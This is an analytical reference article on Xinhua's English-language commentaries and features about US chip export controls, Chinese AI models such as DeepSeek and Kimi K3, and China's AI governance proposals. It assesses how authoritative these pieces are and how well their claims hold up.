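# Xinhua's English Commentaries and Features on US Technology Restrictions and AI

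## What Xinhua's commentaries and features are, and who speaks in them

Xinhua News Agency is China's state news agency and its largest media organisation. Its English service publishes news reports, features and opinion pieces for readers abroad. Since at least November 2022, some of these have attacked American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China, while others praise Chinese work in artificial intelligence (AI) and promote China's proposals for governing it. Many of the opinion pieces have headlines that begin with "Xinhua Commentary". How far they express the Chinese government's views depends on who writes them, what label they carry, and where analysts of Chinese propaganda rank that label among official texts.

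Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, here mainly the chips that train and run AI models. An open-weight model is an AI model that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Xinhua usually calls such models "open-source". Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. "Tech hegemony" is the term Chinese officials and state media use for American efforts to stay technologically dominant by restricting others.

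### The agency and its readers

The Chinese Communist Party founded Xinhua in November 1931 in Ruijin, in the territory it then governed in Jiangxi province, as the Red China News Agency. The agency began broadcasting in English in 1944. It is now formally a state body, ranked as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet, but the Party runs it. Its president, Fu Hua, is also its Party secretary and sits on the Party's Central Committee. In September 2022, three months into the job, Fu promised that "Xinhua will never depart from the party line, not even for a minute". The US State Department designated the agency a foreign mission in 2020, and its American branch registered as a foreign agent in 2021.

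Xinhua's reporters also write restricted bulletins for Chinese officials, which tend to be fuller and less polemical than its public articles. The English commentaries differ most from these bulletins. Xinhua writes them for foreigners and adjusts its message to that audience.

Few of those foreigners need to visit Xinhua's website. The agency has more than 170 bureaus abroad and over 3,600 content-sharing agreements, most of them with media in developing countries, which get its copy free or cheaply. For example, on 15 August 2025 Xinhua released a commentary by Zeng (2025), *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, against proposals in the US Congress to put location trackers in AI chips. Namibia's press agency carried it the same day with its byline and the label "Xinhua Commentary". Two days later China Daily, a state-run English newspaper, reprinted the full text in a column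 called "From the Press", keeping Zeng's name and the word "Xinhua" but dropping the label.

Other outlets also repost Xinhua's news reports. Beijing Review, a state magazine, reposted Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) in June of that year. Reposting news does little harm to a reader's understanding, but reposting a commentary without its label can mislead readers, because the label may be the only part of the headline that marks the piece as opinion.

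### Labels and bylines

The version that went to Namibia has the byline "by Xinhua writer Zeng Yan", which identifies Zeng as a member of Xinhua's staff. The piece contains no other information about Zeng.

Other commentaries have no byline. Xinhua's *The future of AI depends on sharing innovation, not restricting it* (2026) came out on 17 July 2026, the opening day of the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Its only credits are "Source: Xinhua" and "Editor: huaxia". Huaxia is an old name for China, and the same credit appears on the agency's news reports and features, so it doesn't identify anyone. The missing byline may mean that the commentary speaks for Xinhua as an institution, as an unsigned editorial does for a newspaper. But Xinhua does not explain when it signs a commentary and when it doesn't, and the ranking of official texts described below doesn't distinguish signed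 commentaries from unsigned ones.

Xinhua labels articles by outside or pen-named contributors "Guest Opinion". Xin Ping's *U.S. chip ban on China a dangerous game for all* appeared under that label on 21 November 2022, a few weeks after Washington imposed sweeping controls on chips and chip-making equipment. An African news agency carried the article with a note describing Xin as a commentator who writes regularly for Xinhua and three other Chinese state outlets. Xin's *DeepSeek and Chinese model*, from early 2025, ends with a disclaimer that its views "do not necessarily reflect the positions of Xinhua News Agency". The copy with the disclaimer comes from a government website in Hangzhou, the home city of the AI company DeepSeek, and has no "Guest Opinion" label. Neither Zeng's commentary, as China Daily reprinted it, nor the unsigned one of July 2026 has a disclaimer, so Xinhua apparently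 sees some need to distance itself from Xin's articles but not from its own commentaries.

Xinhua runs reported pieces under the heading "China Focus". *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), of 1 December, has a typical structure, combining figures from the state planning commission, remarks by one of the commission's officials, a visit to a test site for industrial software in Shandong province, and an academic's explanation of what the developments mean. The article does not mention the United States, but it is not neutral. Its closing paragraphs set out what the country's AI industry "should" do next, and only the last of them attributes the advice to anyone, citing unnamed "industry insiders".

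The last group consists of plain reports of what officials said, which carry no label. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) relays remarks by Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 17 November. The day before, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The reporter describes the rule and its stated aim in one paragraph, and attributes every judgement on it to Guo or to China.

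On Xinhua's website, this report, the China Focus piece and the unsigned commentary have the same catalogue number and page template. The headline label distinguishes them, but it is not a perfect guide to tone. *U.S. export controls on AI models, chips feared to harm global AI development* (Tsui, Liu and Wu, January 2025) is labelled "Roundup", which Xinhua uses for reports that gather several voices on one subject, yet by its second sentence it refers to Washington's "so-called national security concerns".

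### Xin Ping

Almost everything public about Xin Ping comes from Xin Ping's own author notes. They describe Xin Ping as a commentator on international affairs and list Xinhua, Global Times, China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN as outlets. The note in the DeepSeek article also includes a Gmail address. None of the notes mentions an employer, academic post or earlier career.

The name is suspect because Chinese official bodies often publish under invented names that are puns. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains the method through a June 2022 article praising China's Covid policy. The article appeared under the name "Wang Xingping" on a social media account run by a research centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Wang* sounds like the word for "net", *xing* resembles the first syllable of "information", and *ping* sounds like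 the first syllable of *pinglun*, "commentary". Together they mean "commentary of the Cyberspace Administration". Writing teams inside the office concerned probably draft such texts, and senior officials comment on the drafts.

Read the same way, "Xin Ping" could stand for "Xinhua commentary" or simply "new commentary", but this is a guess. China Media Project does not mention the name, both syllables are ordinary in Chinese names, and the English byline gives no Chinese characters to check the pun against. The disclaimer that the views are the author's alone also counts against the theory, because official pen names exist so that insiders can tell which office is speaking. Xin Ping may be a freelance writer, a staff member under another name or a team. In any case, Xinhua has declined in writing to stand behind the DeepSeek article, and readers have no good reason to give Xin Ping's pieces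 more official weight than the agency does.

### Xinhua Insight and what replaced it

In the mid-2010s, some of Xinhua's longer English features carried another label, "Xinhua Insight". ChinaFile's *Xinhua* page, a selection of the agency's articles, lists an Insight feature on legal reform, evidently from 2014, alongside pieces labelled "China Focus" and "Commentary", so the three labels were in use together. Xinhua's *Chinese robots wow at conference in Beijing* (2016) also carries the Insight label. It is unclear when the agency last used it.

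No Insight piece on US technology restrictions or AI models has been found. The closest is the robot feature, which describes a robotic fish that looks for leaks in underwater pipelines and a machine that plays badminton, then turns to the government's five-year plan for the industry. It does not discuss American policy. It ends with a frank remark from a national lawmaker, Niu Nutao, who says that overseas products still dominate the Chinese market because domestic companies have not mastered the core technology.

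Science and Technology Daily, a different state newspaper, also covers these subjects in the "Insight" section of its English site. Headlines there include "U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd" and "Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?". Anyone who remembers a Chinese state-media "Insight" article about chips or distillation may well have read it in that section.

Xinhua now uses China Focus reports, Roundups and long features with no label where it once used Insight. Xinhua's *China's policy-industry synergy powers AI for inclusive growth* (2026), published two days into that year's WAIC, is structured much like the 2016 robot feature. It opens with a fruit grower near Wuhan loading crates into a self-driving van. Then, under section headings in capitals, company executives describe their products, and government plans follow. The main differences in format from the 2016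 feature are the summary points and large photographs at the top.

### Where analysts rank these texts

Students of Chinese politics sort official texts by how authoritative they are, meaning how far a text states the position of the leadership or government and not just its writer's own wording. The standard account, *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, sets out three ladders side by side. This is more complicated than a single ladder running from government statements down through editorials in People's Daily (the Party's newspaper) and pen-name columns to signed commentary. The three ladders are listed below, each from the highest rung to the lowest.

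| Leadership statements | Official protests | People's Daily commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Foreign Ministry spokesperson's statement | Observer article |
| Provincial Party chief or governor | Foreign Ministry press-briefing remark | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

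The purpose was to interpret Chinese threats of force by charting who said what, and when, before past conflicts. In the clearest case, the border war with Vietnam, the speakers' rank rose as their language grew stronger. In July 1978 only local officials were protesting. People's Daily published its first authoritative comment on the border in September and its first editorial in November. In another editorial on 25 December, the newspaper told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979, and the government issued a statement, the highest level of official protest, the same day.

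Language alone is a poor guide, so the standing of the source deserves attention. Godwin and Miller warn that phrases such as "playing with fire" appear all the time in low-level commentary, where they express little more than displeasure.

Xinhua's commentaries are not on any of the three ladders. Godwin and Miller consider People's Daily the only authoritative channel for media commentary on international disputes, because it speaks in the name of the Central Committee. They call Xinhua the mouthpiece of the State Council and judge its commentary "not authoritative", except for texts it transmits as an "authorized" statement. None of the pieces described above carries that word. "Not authoritative" here means that nobody in the leadership has put an institution's name to the wording. The commentary still comes from a state agency whose president has promised never to leave the Party line.

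It is unclear how far the 2013 ranking still holds. The study cautioned that formats come and go, and the highest-ranking one, the People's Daily "editorial department article", had already disappeared. The study is also inconsistent about "observer" articles. Its table ranks them above quasi-authoritative commentary, but the text at one point counts them as part of it. The ranking was based on military crises, so it may not apply well to trade and technology.

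The main later addition concerns pen names, which the table does not rank separately. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, concluded that pen-name columns represent the views of the body behind them but rank below the premium formats of People's Daily. Zhong Sheng, a People's Daily pen name that sounds like "voice of China", matters most for relations with Washington. According to China Media Project, the newspaper uses it for important pieces on foreign affairs in which the leadership wants its view on record. Pen-name columns therefore rank between commentator articles and ordinary signed articles. No published revision that moves Xinhua's commentaries up or down has surfaced.

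Xinhua's report of Guo Jiakun's remarks of 17 November 2026 is the driest of its pieces but carries the most weight on this ranking. Guo was giving an answer at a routine briefing, the lowest form of official protest, but he was speaking for the Foreign Ministry, and Xinhua only relayed his words. Zeng's livelier commentary, which charges that Washington wants to turn chips into instruments of surveillance, falls outside the ranking.

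## What the commentaries say about US chip controls, and how well the claims hold

Xinhua's writers on chips usually react to a particular American measure, and Washington has changed its measures often, so the dates come first.

### The controls since October 2022

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, barring American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the controls a landmark in US-China relations. Nvidia could still sell China two weaker chips, the A800 and H800, until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. Gregory Allen told Congress that "an enormous number" of these chips went to China in the meantime. Nvidia's disclosed sales there exceeded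 $9 billion over that year.

Nvidia also developed an even more limited chip, the H20, for China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by tightening the licensing rules, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May, between those two decisions, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing, and issued a warning about Huawei's chips that provoked the first commentary discussed below.

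After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and in January 2026 Washington began reviewing applications one by one. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first deliveries in August. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and did not explain why. By then the Chinese government was restricting imports too, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

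The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The rule also covers remote access, in which a Chinese company that cannot import a chip rents time on one in a foreign data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

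### "Washington cannot win tech race through suppression"

Lu, Wang and Zhao (2025) open their Xinhua commentary of 23 May 2025 with Washington's "recent move to extend U.S. export controls on Huawei's Ascend AI chips". They see this as a sign that the United States now relies on suppression because it fears competition.

The move was legal guidance, and the writers leave out its reasoning. General Prohibition 10, a clause in American export law, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store or use an item covered by US rules while knowing that it is linked to a violation of them. BIS argued in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025) that advanced Chinese chips are probably designed with American software or made on equipment that depends on American technology, so designing and making them would probably have required an American licence. If nobody had obtained one,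 anyone using the chips, inside or outside the United States, could face fines or prison. BIS named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

BIS had announced that an existing control already applied to chips designed by a Chinese company and possibly made in China, rather than writing a new control. "Extend" is a loose but fair word for this, because BIS used the guidance to tell companies with no American business that they might be breaking American law.

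Lu and colleagues did not mention on 23 May that the US Commerce Department had softened its warning about Ascend chips, an omission that is harder to defend. In its first press release, the department said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days it replaced that with a milder line about "alerting industry to the risks", which still stands in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). China's Commerce Ministry acknowledged the change on 19 May and said that Beijing had objected to the original announcement, CGTN (2025) reported. China Daily's *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025) gave both the old and new wording in its first sentence on 21 May.

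Anyone who read only Xinhua's commentary would not learn that Washington had backed down even slightly. Mentioning the new wording would have done little to weaken Xinhua's argument, because the ministry said the guidance was just as discriminatory as before, and the guidance still threatens imprisonment.

The commentaries accuse the US of suppression but never mention national security, the reason Washington gives for the controls. They also omit China's own pressure on companies and individuals. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that on 21 May China's Commerce Ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or individual that helped carry out the American measures. The commentaries could have supported the charge of suppression with better evidence than they used. BIS ended its press release by promising to "maintain global AI dominance", which is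 close to what Chinese officials accuse it of wanting. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also describe the controls as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for both civilian and military AI.

The central claim is that American pressure has "accelerated rather than hindered" Chinese technology. Lu and colleagues give two examples. Huawei developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and had just launched a computer that runs on it. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms built AI models that performed about as well as foreign ones with far less computing power.

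Neither example proves that US restrictions accelerated China's progress. The writers introduce Huawei's success with the words "Despite years of being blacklisted", which present the blacklisting as an obstacle rather than a cause. American sanctions gave Huawei a strong reason to write its own software, but an operating system does not need an advanced chip factory, so HarmonyOS is weak evidence about the effect of controls on AI chips. DeepSeek is the better example, since a shortage of chips can push engineers to use them more efficiently. But the shortage was only partial, because China had legally bought many A800s and H800s.

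The writers then quote an American, Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, as saying in April 2025 that China is "not behind" in AI. Fortune printed more of the answer, in which Huang added that China was "right behind us" and very close. He was describing a narrow American lead, which the shortened quotation leaves out. Lu and colleagues also call the remark an "admission", as if it went against Huang's interests. But Nvidia had just disclosed a $5.5 billion charge from the H20 restrictions, so he had good reason to tell Washington that the controls were not working. Oddly, the writers missed a stronger quotation. Lim reported that Huang called the controls a "failure" on 21 May.

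The commentary ends by advising the United States that to out-compete China it needs "more investment, more openness and more confidence, not more suppression". This treats investment and export controls as alternatives, though a government can pursue both. The writers also never explain why China should want the controls lifted if they make China stronger. One sensible explanation is that the controls hurt Chinese companies now but may help Chinese industry later. The writers warn that American policy will slow progress and raise costs for the technology world as a whole, but they never say this about China in particular.

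### "America turns chip trade into a surveillance game"

Zeng's commentary of 15 August 2025 has more reporting in it, but it runs together a news story, a bill and Zeng's own conclusions.

The news story was sound. Reuters had reported that week that American authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to find out whether anyone was diverting them to China. Zeng adds details of a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, which had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and the servers.

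The bill was the Chip Security Act, then only a proposal. Zeng writes that it "would force" manufacturers to build location trackers into chips and "potentially allow" someone to disable them remotely. On this account, only the tracking is a requirement. Yet Zeng's opening sentence puts "hardware kill switches" first, and the expert evidence also emphasizes them. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. His objection to remote disabling has little force against a device that only reports a chip's location. Like Huang, Reber worked for the company that stood to lose sales. Fifteen months later, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate, but did not mention remote disabling.

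Zeng also reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20 and asked for an explanation and supporting documents. The summons shows that the regulator had suspicions or wanted to appear to have them, but Zeng cites no finding that the chip contained a tracker or a kill switch.

From these materials Zeng concludes that Washington is acting on the "instincts of a surveillance empire", and draws a comparison to *The Matrix*. This conclusion goes well beyond the facts. A tracker in a crate shows where the crate goes, and nothing in the commentary suggests that the devices recorded how anyone used the chips. Zeng mentions the risk of diversion only in passing, although American authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

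Zeng is more persuasive on the commercial risk. Hiding devices inside customers' servers is likely to make buyers see American chips as "Trojan horses", and they may then look for other suppliers.

Later events also cast doubt on Zeng's praise for China's "readiness to resume orderly imports" of chips. When Washington allowed exports of a far better chip than the H20, Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

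### Older arguments, and "tech hegemony"

Much of this was already in Xin's Guest Opinion of November 2022. The table compares the three pieces.

| | November 2022 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington turns technology or trade into a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American companies will lose business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumers will pay more | Yes | No | No |
| The controls speed China up | No | Yes | No |
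| Western voices quoted in support | A US historian and the Financial Times, among others | Jensen Huang | David Reber |
| The word "hegemony" | Yes | No | No |

Xin argues that the ban would hurt the United States, but does not claim that it would help China. Xin cites a report that China could account for more than 60 percent of revenue at companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and another that the ban forced at least 43 American executives at Chinese chip companies to quit. Xin concludes that the United States would at best win a "Pyrrhic victory".

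Xinhua was making that claim by September 2023, when the summary under the photograph in *Tech suppression futile in containing China's innovation progress* (Xinhua, 2023) said that blockades have "in effect, accelerated China's innovation". By 2025, the agency's writers could cite DeepSeek as a much better example. The charge of suppression is older than the chip controls. *Suppressing China won't help US tech vitality* (He, 2021), a Xinhua commentary, used it against American blacklisting of Chinese companies and the refusal of visas to Chinese students.

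Chinese media began applying the phrase "tech hegemony" to US chip restrictions in the autumn of 2022. On 14 September, before the controls existed, Ma and Wang (2022) reported in the China Daily article *US' planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* that officials and experts were describing Washington's plans that way. The newspaper applied the phrase to the finished controls on 10 October. Later that month, Lan (2022) attributed the phrase "typical sci-tech hegemony" to the Chinese government in *Say no to tech hegemony*. Xin then described America's "declining technological hegemony" as being on a respirator, and in December a site in northeast China carried Xinhua's *U.S. impedes fair competition by protecting own sci-tech hegemony* (2022).

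So officials were using the phrase before it appeared in these Xinhua pieces, but it doesn't appear in every commentary. Lu and colleagues write of "suppression" and Zeng of "domination" and "empire", so a search for "hegemony" would miss both commentaries.

### Do the controls backfire?

American companies have lost sales. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on the H20, and Huang warned in May 2025 that it would be a "tremendous loss" if American companies were shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*).

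Chinese chipmakers have made large gains despite Washington's efforts to hold them back. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. The article places the performance of Huawei's new 950PR chip between that of Nvidia's H100 and H200. It also cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

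But Beijing also caused some of this. It has been pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and it kept out H200s that Nvidia had permission to sell. Xinhua's defenders could reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. That is plausible, and China has put more money into its chip industry since 2022. But China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and nobody can say how quickly it would have built one without the controls.

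The evidence on computing power suggests the opposite. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, puts the share at about 4 percent in 2026 and expects it to fall to 2 percent in 2027. CFR was arguing for keeping the controls, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but its assumptions favour Huawei. It assumes the company will make two million AI chips in 2026. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, published by Gulf News, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who gave a figure of roughly 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into chips. Some of Huawei's chips contain several dies, so the number of chips would be lower still.

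Shortages of advanced manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limit production, and the controls contribute to both. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe Chinese chip designers competing for limited production lines at SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the best foreign equipment. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume as of late November 2026.

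*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Like CFR, CSIS writes to advise the United States on how to win the AI race.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Xinhua's commentaries comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026, describes the minutes of a meeting with investors. According to the minutes, Liang traced every Chinese disadvantage in talent, models and applications to a lack of computing power, which he blamed on both the limits on buying chips and lower Chinese investment. DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut the gap to between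 three and six months. It also believed it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

Neither Liang Wenfeng nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. According to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, DeepSeek did pause its next round of fundraising a few days later, partly because online reports of the remarks frustrated its founder. A founder raising money for computers also has a reason to tell investors that the company lacks them. The estimate covers only one company, so another Chinese developer may be closer to the front. Still, DeepSeek, which Lu and colleagues cited as proof that pressure helps China, apparently told its investors that the shortage of chips was holding it back.

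Chinese buyers have behaved as if that were true. When Washington allowed them to buy H200s, they bought $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter, while Beijing was restricting the imports. Xinhua's claim is strongest for Chinese chipmakers, which have gained customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The evidence so far is that the controls have slowed the Chinese companies that build AI models but haven't stopped them.

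## How Xinhua presents Chinese AI models and China's governance proposals

Xinhua writes more positively about the models those companies have managed to build than about chips. Its writers tend to start with one product, stress that it is cheap and free to download, quote foreigners who admire it, and end with a call for international cooperation.

### Two articles on DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. *How an open mind matters to DeepSeek's rise from obscurity, world's AI future*, which Xinhua published on 21 February, tries to explain DeepSeek's success. The byline identifies Shi and Ma as Xinhua writers. Neither the copy on a news portal nor the text that East View Press credits to Xinhua (2025) is labelled "Xinhua Commentary", so the article is probably a feature, though it argues a case.

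Shi and Ma begin by writing that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's o1 "at a fraction of the cost", and they quote praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They then attribute R1's success to openness, first citing the model's own response when asked why it had succeeded: "By building an open ecosystem". They mention "other answers" but don't print them. A chatbot's explanation of its own popularity is worthless as evidence. They also cite praise for open source from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman. These are better sources, but both men had an interest in promoting open source because their companies had released open models.

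The writers then say that releasing R1 openly was "consistent with" China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for making AI technologies available on open-source terms. They don't quite credit Beijing with DeepSeek's decision, but a hurried reader could easily think they do. The link has some basis. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, that government support had played a substantial part in the models' success. They also found commercial reasons for releasing models openly, such as winning credibility among researchers abroad and keeping up with rivals that already did so.

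Most of the conclusion comes from Americans. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that a model raising productivity in one country can benefit others too, and the piece ends with a quotation from an MIT Technology Review article about choosing to "race against each other or work together". Shi and Ma mention "artificial barriers" but never name the US chip controls. Acemoglu's point is sound for his two examples, productivity and energy, but it doesn't address Washington's worry about military uses, where one country's gain may well be another's loss.

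Xin, writing about DeepSeek around March 2025, is much blunter. Xin writes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for $5.57 million, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cost up to $100 million. The smaller figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research. As evidence that DeepSeek is open, Xin mentions that anyone can download its app, which is also true of ChatGPT. DeepSeek differed in letting developers download the model itself. However, V3's original licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and DeepSeek dropped such limits only with R1.

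Xin concludes that the AI race "doesn't have to be a zero-sum game". This fits poorly with the rest of the article, where Xin opens with Nvidia and Broadcom shares falling more than 16 percent in a day and calls DeepSeek's rise a "rebuke" to American policy.

### Kimi K3 and the orchard van

Xinhua gave less prominence in 2026 to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In its 19 July feature on AI and "inclusive growth", Xinhua listed K3 among the attractions at that year's WAIC and described it as "the world's largest open-source model", with 2.8 trillion parameters.

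Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 that day, because the company had launched it as an online service and promised to publish the weights (the trained parameters) by 27 July. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), put the same claim in the future tense. Moonshot kept its promise. Under the terms described in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the developer Willison (2026), a company that sells access to AI models and takes more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot calls the model "open weight", not "open source".

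K3 was good enough to justify the attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed it just behind the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests at the time. But K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so most users would still have to pay a provider to run it. Seven providers were soon selling access, mostly at Moonshot's price.

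The feature gives much more space to ordinary users than to K3. With the self-driving van, the fruit grower near Wuhan can make three or four deliveries on a busy morning. He used to make at most one a day, and he says his income has risen by at least 30 to 40 percent. A village doctor in the Lyuliang Mountains, responsible for more than 1,000 residents, uses an AI assistant from Xunfei Healthcare that suggests diagnoses and checks prescriptions. In Chongqing, the local justice bureau pays for businesses to use an AI tool that reviews contracts.

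These are good examples of what Xinhua means by "AI for all", and they are more persuasive than parameter counts. They are also close to advertising. Xinhua reports that Xunfei's system has made more than 1.2 billion diagnostic recommendations, but does not say how many were correct. It then presents the applications as products of China's "broader AI vision" and moves on to the five-year plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua is therefore using local successes to support an international organisation that had nothing to do with them.

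### "The future of AI depends on sharing innovation, not restricting it"

The commentary of 17 July 2026 barely mentions products. Xinhua opens by saying that AI can become either "a weapon in geopolitical rivalry or an engine of shared global progress", and argues that the question that matters is no longer who builds the most powerful system.

Xinhua has told Chinese readers something different. Chinascope's *"China Speed" Lights Up the Global AI Development Map* summarises a Chinese-language Xinhua article from January 2026 that presented AI as a key engine of China's competitiveness and praised Chinese chip and model companies for self-reliance. This is only a summary of one article, but the article seems hard to reconcile with the view that the race doesn't matter.

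The commentary blames "unilateral restrictions and protectionist policies" without naming a country. In May 2025, Lu and colleagues had warned that American policy would slow technology down, but this commentary says the "real danger" is that a divided AI industry will leave many countries, especially developing ones, "on the margins of the next technological revolution".

This argument is stronger than the ones about China's own losses, because most countries have neither advanced chips nor a leading AI company. Washington's November 2026 rule on chip exports to countries such as Indonesia and Brazil later gave Xinhua a good example. But a poor country may lack electricity, data centres or engineers whatever the two powers do, and the commentary offers no evidence of how much of the gap restrictions cause.

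Xinhua's remedy is a list of Chinese initiatives, which commit their signatories or authors to rather little:

- The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All is a Chinese offer of training. Its most definite promise was ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.
- The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in 2025, recommends steps to governments, companies and international bodies. It binds none of them.
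- The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative invites other countries to work with China on putting AI to use in their economies and public services. Joining in is voluntary.
- The WAICO agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, is a treaty that creates an organisation.

WAICO is the most substantial of these. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. It mentions neither inspections nor limits on what members may build. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development.

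The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that no major Western democracy joined. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) calls China's record with technology governance organisations "patchy at best". But Alex Colville argues in *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian security think tank ASPI, that having weaker countries as members helps Beijing because it can set the agenda. Both may be right, since Beijing could set the agenda of an organisation that does little.

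### Xi's speech and the missing risks

Xinhua posted the commentary at 8.52 on the morning that Xi Jinping opened WAIC, apparently before he spoke, and it does not mention him. Much of it still matches *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). Both call for a "people-centered approach", list several of the same initiatives and promise developing countries a larger share of AI's benefits. Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is more specific than any complaint in the commentary.

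Xi also made new promises. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These promises are modest, but anyone can check in 2031 whether China kept them, whereas the commentary makes no comparable promises.

The two texts differ most on risk, which the commentary covers in three sentences. Xinhua concedes that openness needs "responsible governance" and says worries about "safety, privacy, ethics and misuse" call for coordination because no country can manage them alone. The commentary doesn't explain any of these four worries, and uses them mainly as another reason to oppose unilateral action.

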